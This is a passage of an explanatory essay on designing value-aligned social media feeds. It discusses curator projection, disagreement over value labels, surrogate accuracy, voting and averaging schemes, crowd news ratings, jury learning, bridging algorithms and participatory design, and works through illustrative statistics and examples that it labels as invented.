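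At least two participants noticed that their own politics could influence their choices and tried to prevent it. One admitted that "my own biases as a liberal person" might be affecting a judgement, but refused to exclude posts just because they came from a conservative source. Another disagreed with most of what a featured politician says and tried to keep those views out of the decision. Their comments don't show whether they succeeded, and participants who projected their politics without noticing couldn't have reported it.

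The lean itself could have arisen without any projection, because participants chose their own personas. Kim and colleagues do not report how many people chose each one. Suppose that all eight Democrats chose the Activist, all four Republicans chose the Young Conservative and the other eight people chose the Free Thinker. Suppose also that everyone served their persona perfectly, and that the ideal slants were −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The average slant would be

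$$\frac{8(-0.5)+4(+0.5)+8(0)}{20}=-0.1$$

These feeds lean left on average because more of them are for a liberal.

A preference for reliable sources could have the same effect. Kim and colleagues give the New York Times, CNN, NBC News and Fox News as examples of trustworthy outlets. If the first three count as left-leaning (−1) and Fox as right-leaning (+1), their average slant is −0.5. The untrustworthy examples are Breitbart, Daily Kos and Dan Bongino, two from the right and one from the left, with an average of +0.33. A curator who picked posts from these seven outlets only by their reliability ratings would build a left-leaning feed, even without knowing anything about politics. Participants did put sources with higher ratings near the top, so this preference probably explains some of the lean.

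Comparing the Democrats' feeds with the Republicans' would not help much, because three of the four Republicans were among the participants who built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one, either on purpose or because they didn't know the sources. Their feeds may well have leaned right, as the engagement-ranked feed did, but for reasons that have little to do with projecting conservative views.

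The slant score would also miss some of the choices that matter most. It has only three levels, so a post from Fox News and one from a hyper-partisan Republican page presumably both count as +1. If Claire replaces the Daily Caller with Fox News, she changes what the persona reads without changing the feed's slant score.

### A design that could separate the explanations

A better study would recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, then randomly assign half of each party to build feeds for a liberal persona and half for a conservative one, all from the same inventory. Here are some invented results.

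| Curators | Mean slant for liberal persona | Mean slant for conservative persona | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Republicans | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Average | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Let $c$ be −1 for Democratic curators and +1 for Republican ones, and let $p$ be −1 for the liberal persona and +1 for the conservative one. The mean slant in each cell is then

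$$\text{slant}=m+a\,c+b\,p$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a$ is the curator effect and $b$ is the persona effect. Here $m$ is 0. Each effect is half the difference between two averages:

$$a=\frac{0.2-(-0.2)}{2}=0.2 \qquad\qquad b=\frac{0.3-(-0.3)}{2}=0.3$$

For Democrats choosing for the conservative persona, the formula gives 0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, as in the table. Changing the curator's party shifts the slant by 0.4, and changing the persona shifts it by 0.6. These curators respond to the persona more than to their own politics, but a Democrat still builds the conservative persona a feed that barely leans right.

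The example is simple because the curator's party makes the same difference for both personas. In real data, it might matter more for one of them. For instance, Democrats and Republicans might build similar liberal feeds but different conservative ones. A single curator effect would then be misleading, and the researcher would need another term in the formula to let the effect vary by persona.

Even a clear curator effect would not prove projection. Democrats and Republicans may know different outlets or hold different views about what everyone should see, and nobody can randomly assign people to a party.

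A curator effect of zero would not rule out projection either, because stereotyping can offset it. Suppose curators give personas from their own side a slant of 0.4 in the expected direction, but exaggerate the other side's tastes and give those personas a slant of 0.7. Feeds curated by Democrats would then average +0.15 and those curated by Republicans −0.15, so the curator effect would be −0.15. This exaggeration moves feeds away from the curator's own side, while projection moves them towards it. The two could therefore cancel out, leaving a curator effect of zero even though curators were misjudging people in both ways.

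The study also needs real young liberals and conservatives to build their own feeds from the same posts, as a standard for judging the curators. If the conservatives' feeds have a slant of +0.5, the Democratic curators in the table were off by 0.4. If their feeds have a slant of +0.1, the Democratic curators were right and the Republican curators went too far.

Each curator should also build a feed for themselves and say which posts nobody should see. If the feed Claire builds for the Young Conservative is closer to her own than real young conservatives' feeds are, she is probably projecting. If she rejects hyper-partisan pages for everyone, including herself, she is probably making an open judgement. Giving source ratings to a random half of the curators would show how much not knowing the sources affects their choices.

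This would take more than 20 people. If the feeds that curators from the same party made for the same persona had a standard deviation of 0.4, a study would need about 16 curators from each party for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 between the parties, and more than 60 from each to detect a gap of 0.2.

### Seeing one's own values in a post

A person's own values can also affect a feed before anyone chooses posts, because ranking a feed by values requires judging which values each post expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used Schwartz's 19 values to test how far people agree on these judgements.

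The researchers collected posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and chose a sample in which the rarer values would appear often enough to study. Then 1,079 people labelled 5,211 of these posts. Each labelled 30 picked at random, which gave 32,370 sets of labels and a median of six people per post. They rated each value from 0 to 6. To save time, they began with broad groups of values and rated the individual values only in groups they thought the post expressed.

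To compare two people, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how strongly each person saw them in the post and correlated the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.201. It rose to 0.260 when they compared each person with the average of everyone else who had labelled the post.

This is low agreement, especially since everyone had completed a short training and passed a test, although two right answers out of four were enough to pass. But the measure understates agreement. Suppose two people each see one value in a post and score the other 18 at 0. If they see different values, they agree on 17 of the 19 scores, but their correlation is slightly below zero. If neither sees any value, they agree completely, but the post drops out of the calculation because there is nothing to rank.

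On a simpler measure, one person's score for a value differed from the others' average by 1.11 points. People disagreed most about caring and humility, at 1.62 points each, and least about personal security, at 0.41. That low figure may only mean that people seldom saw personal security in a post.

In many of the disagreements, neither reader seems mistaken. One post reported a footballer thanking a fourth-grade teacher. One reader saw gratitude to someone who had helped, which fits dependability and caring, while another saw a story about the footballer's success. In a post warning of a solar storm, one reader saw concern for the public, and another thought of the northern lights and the beauty of the earth.

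Epstein and colleagues also checked whether people's own values predicted their labels, and found that they did for 8 of the 19:

- dominance, resources and achievement
- self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions and stimulation
- personal security and societal security

At the usual 5% threshold, 19 tests would produce about one such result by chance. Republicans were also more likely than others to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, concern for nature and both kinds of self-direction in a post. People labelled randomly chosen posts, so these patterns are unlikely to come from differences in the posts they got.

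Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. That is plausible, but someone who cares about achievement may also be better at noticing it. Some people may also give high scores on every question, including those about themselves. For the other 11 values, people's own values did not predict their labels.

Misreading the value in a post is also different from misjudging what a person wants. Claire could misread a Daily Caller post about border security as dominance, where many conservatives would see societal security, and still be right that the persona would rather not have it in his feed. But the two errors can add up. If a platform gets most of its labels from people like Claire, the Young Conservative may ask for more societal security and not get the posts in which he sees it.

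### How well people choose for others

Participants in the persona study had to imagine what somebody else would want. Most people expect this to make them more accurate. Eyal and colleagues described tests of this skill to 336 people, and about 68% predicted that taking the other person's perspective would improve the results.

Across 25 experiments, people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes were on average slightly less accurate than people who were not (d = −0.23, about a quarter of a standard deviation). They tended to rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no better.

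In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues also tested asking the other person directly. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the questions.

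| Preparation | Exact predictions out of 20 | Correlation with partner's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 0.39 |
| Asking about the even-numbered questions | 7.4 | 0.65 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered questions | 6.4 | 0.66 |
| Asking about all the questions | 8.6 | 0.81 |

Asking helped a lot, but people who asked about half of the questions improved only on that half. Eyal and colleagues had chosen unrelated questions, so knowing the answer to one didn't help predict the others. People also had little idea how well they had done. On average, they thought they had predicted almost 14 answers exactly, but the true average was about 6. Those who had asked their partner were not clearly more confident than the rest.

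Claire is in a worse position than these couples, since she has read only a few lines about the Young Conservative. The results also cast doubt on whether the participants' efforts at restraint were enough. A liberal who tries hard to set aside liberal views may well project less, but won't learn what a conservative wants by doing so.

Medical researchers have studied how well people choose for others when much more is at stake. When a patient is too ill to choose a treatment, doctors often ask a relative or another surrogate what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test surrogates by giving both people the same hypothetical cases. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. A systematic review cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life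 surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates are right about 68% of the time.

Some of these correct answers show little insight. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. In one case, 96% of surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted it, and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would. Two sets of answers with those proportions would match about 95.1% of the time even if surrogates knew nothing about their own patient. A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the surrogates used:

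$$\kappa=\frac{0.960-0.951}{1-0.951}\approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean no better than chance. If researchers tested curators on whether users want accurate news, curators who projected their own views would look as perceptive as those who understood users, because nearly everyone wants accurate news. Researchers can better tell the two apart with a post that divides people, such as the one from the Daily Caller.

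Surrogates do seem to bring in their own wishes. Marks and Arkes (2008) studied seriously ill patients and their surrogates and found, according to *Research Advance Directives*, that the judgements of 62.5% of surrogates represented what the surrogate wished for the patient rather than what the patient preferred. Such a wish is not necessarily projection, however. A daughter may know that her father would refuse a ventilator and still want him to have it. *Prediction of life-story narrative* reports another study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. Claire does the same if she leaves out the partisan site for the persona's own good.

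People also make the opposite mistake and imagine their political opponents as more different from them than they are. For *The Parties in our Heads* (2017), Ahler and Sood asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 what share of each party's supporters belonged to various groups. On average, respondents thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were. They thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did.

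Ahler and Sood explain this with an account of stereotypes by Bordalo and colleagues. A characteristic $c$ seems typical of a group $g$ when this ratio is high:

$$\frac{\Pr(c\mid g)}{\Pr(c\mid \text{not } g)}$$

Suppose that 10% of young conservatives read a partisan site and 1% of other people do. Young conservatives are ten times as likely to read it, so the site seems typical of them, even though 90% of them don't read it. A curator who stereotypes in this way would put the site in the Young Conservative's feed. If Claire leaves it out, such stereotyping is probably not the reason.

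People made larger errors about the other party than about their own. Democrats overestimated the share of stereotypical groups among Democrats by 214% on average, and Republicans overestimated it by 306%. The people most interested in politics generally made the largest errors, so recruiting well-informed curators might make the problem worse. When Ahler and Sood offered people in another sample a small payment for each accurate answer, the answers did not improve, which suggests that people believed their answers. These errors concern who belongs to a party, not what its members read, but curators who think Republicans are richer and older than they are are unlikely to guess a young Republican's tastes correctly.

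### What could be done about it

The easiest remedy is to ask a clearer question. In the surrogate studies, relatives were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. Curators could likewise build one feed that the persona would choose and another that they think the persona should see. Claire could then put the Daily Caller in the first and leave it out of the second. This would separate her guesses about the persona from her own judgements, though it won't improve the guesses.

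Information about sources helps curators who don't recognise them. In the persona study, one participant didn't know how reliable a source was and relied instead on the post having a link for further reading. A reliability rating would have been more useful. But if the highly rated sources lean left, curators who follow the ratings will build left-leaning feeds, and conservatives may reasonably ask who did the rating. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by choosing an inventory with similar ratings for liberal and conservative sources.

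Curators could also use information about the group they are choosing for. When Ahler and Sood gave people the correct figures for the other party, those people came to see its supporters as less extreme. Claire could similarly be given a list of what conservatives in their early twenties actually read.

Asking real members of the group is better still, though the medical evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and another of 60 pairs in which listening to the patient talk about values helped surrogates. However, *I Wish I Knew* reports that earlier conversations may make no significant difference. The experiment with couples may explain why, since asking about one question did not help with the others. A general chat about conservative values may not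 tell Claire what to do with a particular post, so she should ask about specific posts.

If young conservatives are available to answer questions, a platform probably doesn't need Claire to find out what they want. It could let them build the feeds themselves, or recruit curators who resemble the persona, since their projections are more often right. Claire is more useful for asking what people should see, because what young conservatives read also affects others.

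Answering that question requires curators from both sides, in equal numbers for each persona. In the invented results, balancing the curators would give the conservative persona an average slant of +0.3. If real conservatives want +0.5, this is closer than the Democrats' +0.1 but further off than the Republicans' attempt, so balance is a poor way to find out what somebody wants. Balance does stop one party from setting the default just because more of its members took part. But it can't remove a bias that both parties share, and an average can hide a disagreement that a rule for combining votes would have to settle.

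Value labels need a different remedy. Epstein and colleagues compared several ways of predicting one person's labels.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the person's own labels |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other people who labelled the post | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
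| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

For the adjusted version, they first had 51 people label the same 30 posts, and picked the 25 questions that best captured how people differed. One of them asks how much a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays reflects hedonism. A new user answers these questions, and a statistical model uses the answers to adjust the predicted labels for every other post. The adjustment doesn't require the user's party, age or sex.

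The gain over the trained model was a modest 0.04, but it was larger for Republicans and for men, so a single set of labels may serve some groups less well than others. With personalised labels, the Young Conservative's request for societal security would bring up posts that he thinks express it. Personalised labels would be less suitable for checking what a platform promotes to the public, since that requires the same labels for every reader.

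They also require a real user. Many people would presumably skip a 25-question survey, and a persona can't answer one. Claire could fill it in for the persona, but the labels would then rest on her guesses about how a young conservative reads a post.

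## Turning many people's answers into one ranking

Even if Claire guessed right about every user, the users would still disagree, and a platform can have only one default feed, so somebody has to combine their answers. Somebody also has to choose the questions and decide whether the platform must follow the result, and whoever does that may have more influence than all the people who answered.

In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand and colleagues sort projects by how much control participants have. In consultation, designers informally ask people their opinions. Involvement gives people a more substantial chance to contribute to decisions. In participation, they guide the design and can even set the agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say in the project's goals and outcomes. Ordinary industry practice mostly falls short of all four. A company shows two versions of a feed to different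 users, counts their clicks and keeps the version that did better on a measure the company picked.

Ekstrand and colleagues argue that any system meant to do social good depends on a judgement about what is good. If only the designers make that judgement, they may impose their idea of the good on people who don't share it, or harm the people they meant to help. So the people a system affects should share control over its objectives, its data and the tests it must pass before launch. Sliders don't give users this control, because users have no say over which sliders exist.

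This is a good argument against designers deciding alone, but a weaker one for expecting shared decisions to turn out well. Ekstrand and colleagues admit that much of the work on methods has yet to be done, and they expect it to start with small systems.

Ekstrand and colleagues discuss the case of Kiva, a website where people fund small loans. Researchers interviewed its employees about what would make its recommendations fair and heard a wide range of ideas, which the designers then had to turn into formulas. Ekstrand and colleagues warn that this step can lose details that practitioners find too obvious to mention, and they suggest taking the formulas back to the people concerned. They cite a project on social media and dating sites that did this in focus groups and also encouraged participants to write their own definitions of fairness.

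### When an average hides a disagreement

The simplest way to combine answers is to average them. Suppose a platform collects everyone's value sliders and uses the average weights for its default feed. Half the users set tradition to +1 and the other half set it to −1. The average is

$$0.5\times(+1)+0.5\times(-1)=0$$

and tradition vanishes from the ranking. A post about a village festival, with a tradition label of 6, now gets no points for it. Every user had the strongest possible view about tradition, and the platform ends up with the default it would have chosen if nobody had cared.

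Ignoring tradition might be a fair compromise, but the platform should know that it is making one. It could check the standard deviation of the users' weights, which is 1 when they are split and 0 when they are all indifferent. If they are split, it could reserve some places in the feed for each side's choices.

Averages also depend on how strongly people feel. If 60% of users want slightly more tradition (+0.25) and 40% want much less (−1), the average is 0.15 − 0.40, or −0.25, so the feed demotes tradition, although a majority vote would have promoted it. Either result is defensible. The minority seems to care four times as much, but nobody can check that one person's −1 means the same as another's. The majority also has a reason to exaggerate, because if they all move their sliders to +1, the average rises to +0.2 and the feed promotes tradition.

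### A vote among models

The food-donation project that Stray and colleagues cite shows how a group can build a ranking together. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its dispatchers choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. Dispatchers handled over 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas would be fairer but might mean longer drives.

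The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each first answered 40 to 50 questions about pairs of invented recipients. For example, one might be a short drive away in a comfortable area and the other farther away in a poor one. The recipients differed on up to eight factors, including travel time, poverty and how recently they had received food.

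From these choices, Lee and colleagues' software built a model of each participant. It assumes that participant $i$ gives recipient $x$ a score of

$$\mu_i(x)=\beta_i\cdot x$$

where $x$ lists the recipient's factors and $\beta_i$ lists the weight that the participant seems to put on each. This is the same weighted sum as in the slider experiment, but the software infers the weights from choices. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Fifteen people eventually compared the two, and ten picked the model that had learned from their choices.

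The two methods sometimes drew out different views. One member of staff favoured poverty and income when writing rules, but thought about daily operations and travel time when choosing between pairs. She kept the model based on pairs. Another participant kept the rule he had written, though it predicted only 76% of his choices in a new test and the learned model predicted 90%, because he believed policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A researcher who offers only one method therefore partly decides which of a person's views will count.

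When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With $m$ options, the option in position $k$ of a ranking gets $m-k$ points, and the option with the most points overall wins. All but one of the participants thought voting power should depend on people's roles, and their average answer gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

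Those shares can decide the result. In this invented case, everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 46 | Pantry | School | Shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | School | Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Pantry | School |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | School | Pantry |

The pantry gets 46 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 111 points, the shelter 54 × 2 = 108 and the school 81. The pantry wins, although three of the four groups, with 54 of the 100 votes, put the shelter first. If each group had 25 votes, the shelter would win with 150 points to 75 for each of the others.

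Lee and colleagues tested the real models on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the models. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations, up from about 5%. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These figures come from a simulation, so they don't show how volunteers would have responded to the new trips. Some of the gain was also possible without a vote, since picking recipients at random would have cut the index to 32.

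Participants said that taking part made them trust the algorithm and the charity more. Eight of the 23 had dropped out after the first session or two, mostly because their schedules or jobs changed, so these reports come from those who stayed. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty and access to food, lost some trust in the charity when she saw that its staff gave those factors less weight. She also wondered whether the other participants had taken as much care as she had. Through the process, staff discovered that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations, and one realised that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed.

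A feed is harder to run this way. The charity's software took about five seconds per donation, and Lee and colleagues say their method doesn't suit decisions that must be made in under a second. They also worked with only a few factors that everybody understood, and a social media post has no obvious equivalent of a poverty rate.

### Asking a crowd which news to trust

A platform can ask people to rate sources instead of individual posts. There are far fewer newspapers than articles, and a newspaper's reliability changes slowly. Facebook announced such a plan in January 2018 and was criticized for it, according to MIT News. Readers might trust sources that suit their politics, or not know enough to judge. They might also lie about which sources they trust once they know their answers will change what other people see.

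Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested all three worries. They asked 984 Americans how much they trusted each of 30 news sites: ten mainstream, ten hyper-partisan and ten that published mostly false stories. The researchers told half the participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook so that more people would see the sites that scored well.

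Participants trusted mainstream sites much more than the other two kinds, confirming an earlier study by Pennycook and Rand. Their ratings also agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans trusted mainstream sites less than Democrats did, but supporters of both parties could tell them from the rest. Knowing that the ratings would affect a feed made the ratings slightly more polarised along party lines, but did not significantly reduce people's ability to tell good sites from bad.

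That is encouraging, but people have little reason to exaggerate in a single survey run by strangers. A political party could ask its supporters to mark down a hostile newspaper, and they would have more reason to do it if they knew the ratings counted every month. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand's main defence is to invite a sample of users, as an opinion poll does, instead of letting anyone vote. An organised group then can't flood the ratings unless many of its members happen to be invited. Invited users can still exaggerate, though the experiment suggests that few do so by much.

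The food charity's vote has a similar weakness. If the staff in the example think the shelter is second best, an honest ranking would give it another 46 points, and it would win. If they rank it last instead, the pantry wins. Lee and colleagues consider this tactic nearly useless in their system, because each model votes on many unforeseeable future donations, and a false ranking might backfire on the next one. Their argument is weaker for news, where a partisan who wants to push a particular newspaper down the feed can expect it to appear every day.

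It is also fairly easy to tell a national newspaper from a site that invents stories, and ratings that do so don't show which of two good newspapers should come first. Rand told MIT News that the approach was promising for removing "really bad content".

### Choosing whose answers count

If Nadia's whole town votes on which posts are abusive, the hostel's few residents will hardly affect the answer, although they are the ones who receive the abuse.

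*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person running the system decide whose judgements count. The researchers started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed with each other about 36% of the time. An ordinary classifier learns roughly the majority's opinion, so the researchers instead trained a model to predict how each of the thousands of raters would respond to a new comment.

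The operator then specifies who should fill 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men. The software draws matching raters from the data, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result, along with how often the juries disagreed.

Suppose that a post about the hostel comes up, that neighbours would rate it 0.5 and residents 3, and that an average above 1 counts as toxic. A jury of ten neighbours and two residents gives

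$$\frac{10(0.5)+2(3)}{12}\approx 0.92$$

so the post passes. With nine neighbours and three residents, the average is about 1.13 and it fails. The software can search for this kind of change, the smallest one that would reverse a verdict. An operator who sees that everything hangs on one seat at least knows that the choice of jury is deciding the case. The operator can also vary the jury by subject, perhaps reserving four seats for whichever group a post discusses.

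Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries and could analyse 16 of their answers. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original data would imply, and they changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jury can therefore change verdicts in practice, but the study doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because there is no agreed right answer to compare them with.

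The jury model's predictions about individuals were at least more accurate than a standard classifier's, with an average error of 0.61 points instead of 0.90. For Black raters, the standard classifier's error rose to 1.12 points, while the jury model's was 0.65, close to its error for everyone else.

Juries like these could help label the values in a feed's posts when readers disagree about what a post expresses. They address the worry about majorities only if the operator wants them to, because the operator could also fill all 12 seats with neighbours. The raters have very little power, because they rated some comments once and the software now casts votes in their name on comments they have never seen.

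### Posts that both sides approve of

Another way to limit a majority is to require support from more than one group. Suppose 60% of users belong to one political group and 40% to another. In the larger group, 90% approve of a partisan post, compared with 10% in the smaller one. Its overall approval is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10% = 58%. In each group, 55% approve of a second post, so its overall approval is also 55%.

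The partisan post wins on overall approval, 58% to 55%. If each post is scored by its approval in the group that likes it less, the partisan post loses, 10% to 55%. Ranking methods that favour posts with support across a divide are called bridging. X already uses bridging in Community Notes to choose which user-written corrections to show on posts, though that system doesn't order the feed.

There are several ways to calculate support across a divide, and they can give different results. The table adds two posts and a measure of balance, which is the lower approval rate divided by the higher.

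| Post | Larger group | Smaller group | Overall | Less favourable group | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan | 90% | 10% | 58% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Common ground | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1 |
| Widely liked | 90% | 70% | 82% | 70% | 0.78 |
| Forgettable | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The widely liked post ranks first by overall approval, and also when each post is scored by its approval in the group that likes it less. A rule based on balance ranks it third, behind a post that almost nobody liked, because balance measures whether the groups agree, and they may agree that a post isn't worth reading.

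Bridging also helps only the groups that the formula counts. A post that blames the hostel's residents for the town's troubles could easily win 55% approval from both political parties, and it would then rank as high as the post about common ground. The platform could count the residents as a third group, so that their disapproval would push the post down the ranking. But any small group counted this way could do the same to a post that criticised it, even if the criticism was deserved. Somebody has to decide which groups get this protection, because the formula doesn't determine that.

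### Five feeds and six questions

An experiment with about 1,500 Americans compared bridging with other ways of ranking posts. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) first reported the experiment, with mixed conclusions that stayed the same in the version published in 2026.

In the first stage, nearly 500 people voted on 72 short posts that argued for or against six claims. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. Participants could vote a post up, vote it down or pass. They voted up 57% of the posts that agreed with their existing beliefs and 24% of those that didn't. They were also more likely to vote, up or down, on toxic posts than on others.

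In the second stage, about 1,000 new participants gave their opinion on each claim from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and gave their opinion again. Burton and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

- at random
- by total engagement, counting votes up and down
- by personalised engagement, which meant upvotes from people on the reader's own political side
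- by bridging, which meant the most balanced ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes
- by an accuracy-based rule (they call it "intelligence-based"), which favoured posts that the other side had voted up and the reader's own side had passed over

The last rule is meant to show people good arguments that their own side tends to neglect. Burton and colleagues included it because agreement isn't always desirable. For example, it doesn't help if everyone agrees that the sea won't rise by a foot when it will.

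To compare two feeds, they drew many groups of 100 participants from each and calculated how often a group from one did better than a group from the other. A figure of 50% means no difference. They measured consensus by whether participants' views on the three matters of opinion moved closer together. They measured accuracy by comparing both the group's average prediction and the typical individual's prediction with what happened.

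| Compared with | Bridging better for consensus | Accuracy-based better for group accuracy | Accuracy-based better for individual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Accuracy-based | 33% | – | – |

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement but less than all the other feeds, including the random one. Burton and colleagues call this partial support because they had decided in advance to use that term if a feed beat at least one other. Their measure of bridging may have contributed to the poor result, since a post can have a balanced ratio even when both sides found it forgettable. Ranking posts by how much the less favourable group liked them might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test this.

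The accuracy-based feed did better than three of its rivals but much worse than the total-engagement feed, although readers found the latter's posts the least civil and most emotional. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the accuracy-based feed beat engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures this is true only of personalised engagement ranking.

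The personalised engagement feed did worst overall, producing less consensus and less accurate beliefs than any other feed, yet its readers gave it the most upvotes and rated its posts the most insightful. People's approval of a feed is therefore a poor guide to what it does to their beliefs, whether they show that approval through votes, surveys or clicks. But a platform can't ignore approval. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, Lorenz-Spreen points out that a feed that could improve discussion is of little use if people leave the platform.

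These results shouldn't carry much weight in choosing a ranking rule. The effects varied a lot by topic, and there were only three predictions, so a feed that happened to push people towards expecting a hot July looks accurate because July was hot. Each feed also had only about 200 readers, whom the researchers reshuffled into thousands of overlapping groups, so the percentages don't show how much the results might change with different people. The experiment does show that changing the counting rule can affect what people believe after reading just three posts.

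### Talking before voting

All these methods take people's answers as they are. In public deliberation, a group of people, often chosen by lot, hears evidence and discusses a question before deciding it. They can change their minds or discover that they were answering different questions.

Discussion might reveal that, of the users who split evenly over tradition, one half wants to see village festivals and the other half wants to stop seeing posts that condemn the way they live. A feed could promote the festival posts and demote the condemning ones. Averaging the users' slider settings would not produce this solution, because both kinds of post carry the same label.

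No deliberative body appears to have decided how a platform ranks its feed. The closest examples are in moderation, where Gordon and colleagues mention juries of platform members that rule on disputed decisions, which can make the decisions seem more legitimate, and Facebook's Oversight Board, which sets precedents. Ruling on whether a post should stay up is a much smaller task than choosing what everyone sees first.

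Outside social media, the food charity came closer. Five participants met for an hour to discuss the Borda rule and whether every group should have an equal say, and the charity's software used weights based on what they and later interviewees said. A similar division of labour seems sensible for a feed. A group that meets for a few weekends can't review millions of posts, but it could decide which values the default should include, which groups a bridging formula should recognise and how to treat a value the public disagrees about. Lee and colleagues suggest that deliberation may be most necessary where opinions are polarised. It is also hardest to do well there, since confident speakers can dominate a discussion and whoever writes the briefing papers can steer it.

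### Who takes part, and what they can decide

The people who take part are rarely typical. Lee and colleagues recruited volunteers through the charity's mailing list, and all but one were white. Of the 16 who answered questions about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. The people who ate the donated food took no part, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about how donations worked. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The staff had to guess what others would want and, like Claire, could project their own views onto them.

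Better sampling can fix part of this. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand used quotas to match the country's mix of ages, sexes, ethnic groups and regions. But even a perfect sample of a platform's users would leave out hostel residents who never open the app. A platform therefore needs to seek out the people its posts discuss as well as those who read them. Adjusting the numbers afterwards can't make up for leaving them out. Gordon and colleagues' software will not seat members of a group if the data contain too few of them, and prompts the operator to collect more.

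Even a representative group may have no real influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) argues that participatory AI projects lack shared principles, so "participation" can describe almost anything from a single workshop to shared control. Looking at what participants don't decide helps show how much influence they have.

| Method | What participants supply | What somebody else decides |
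| --- | --- | --- |
| Designing a feed for a persona | A sample feed and their reasons | Whether anyone uses either |
| Rating news sources | Trust scores | How far the scores move a post |
| Modelled juries | Past ratings | Who gets a seat, and what a verdict does |
| Bridging | Votes on posts | Which groups count, and the formula |
| The food charity's vote | Their own model and views on voting power | The factors on offer, and each final match |

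Even at the charity, a dispatcher chose from the 12 highest-scoring organisations and could overrule the vote. Participants mostly liked this because a dispatcher might have information that wasn't in the models, such as one staff member's example of a group that loves peaches and bakes pies with them. A platform with the same freedom would be harder to trust because it earns money from the feed, whereas the charity had no financial interest in who got the food.

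Consultation is still useful because it can correct a designer's mistaken assumptions, as it did with the volunteers and their long drives. A platform that only wants advice should tell participants so before they give up their time. If it promises more, people can check the promise by asking whether participants could have stopped the launch. By Ekstrand and colleagues' standard, full co-production requires participants to have as much authority as the designers to decide whether a system is fit to use.

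### What it costs

Asking people is fairly cheap. The survey company that recruited participants for the study of news sites charged $1 per participant, so a platform could repeat the survey every month for less than one engineer's salary. The platform may also need fewer people than that study did. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts judged the accuracy of posts about as well as experts did.

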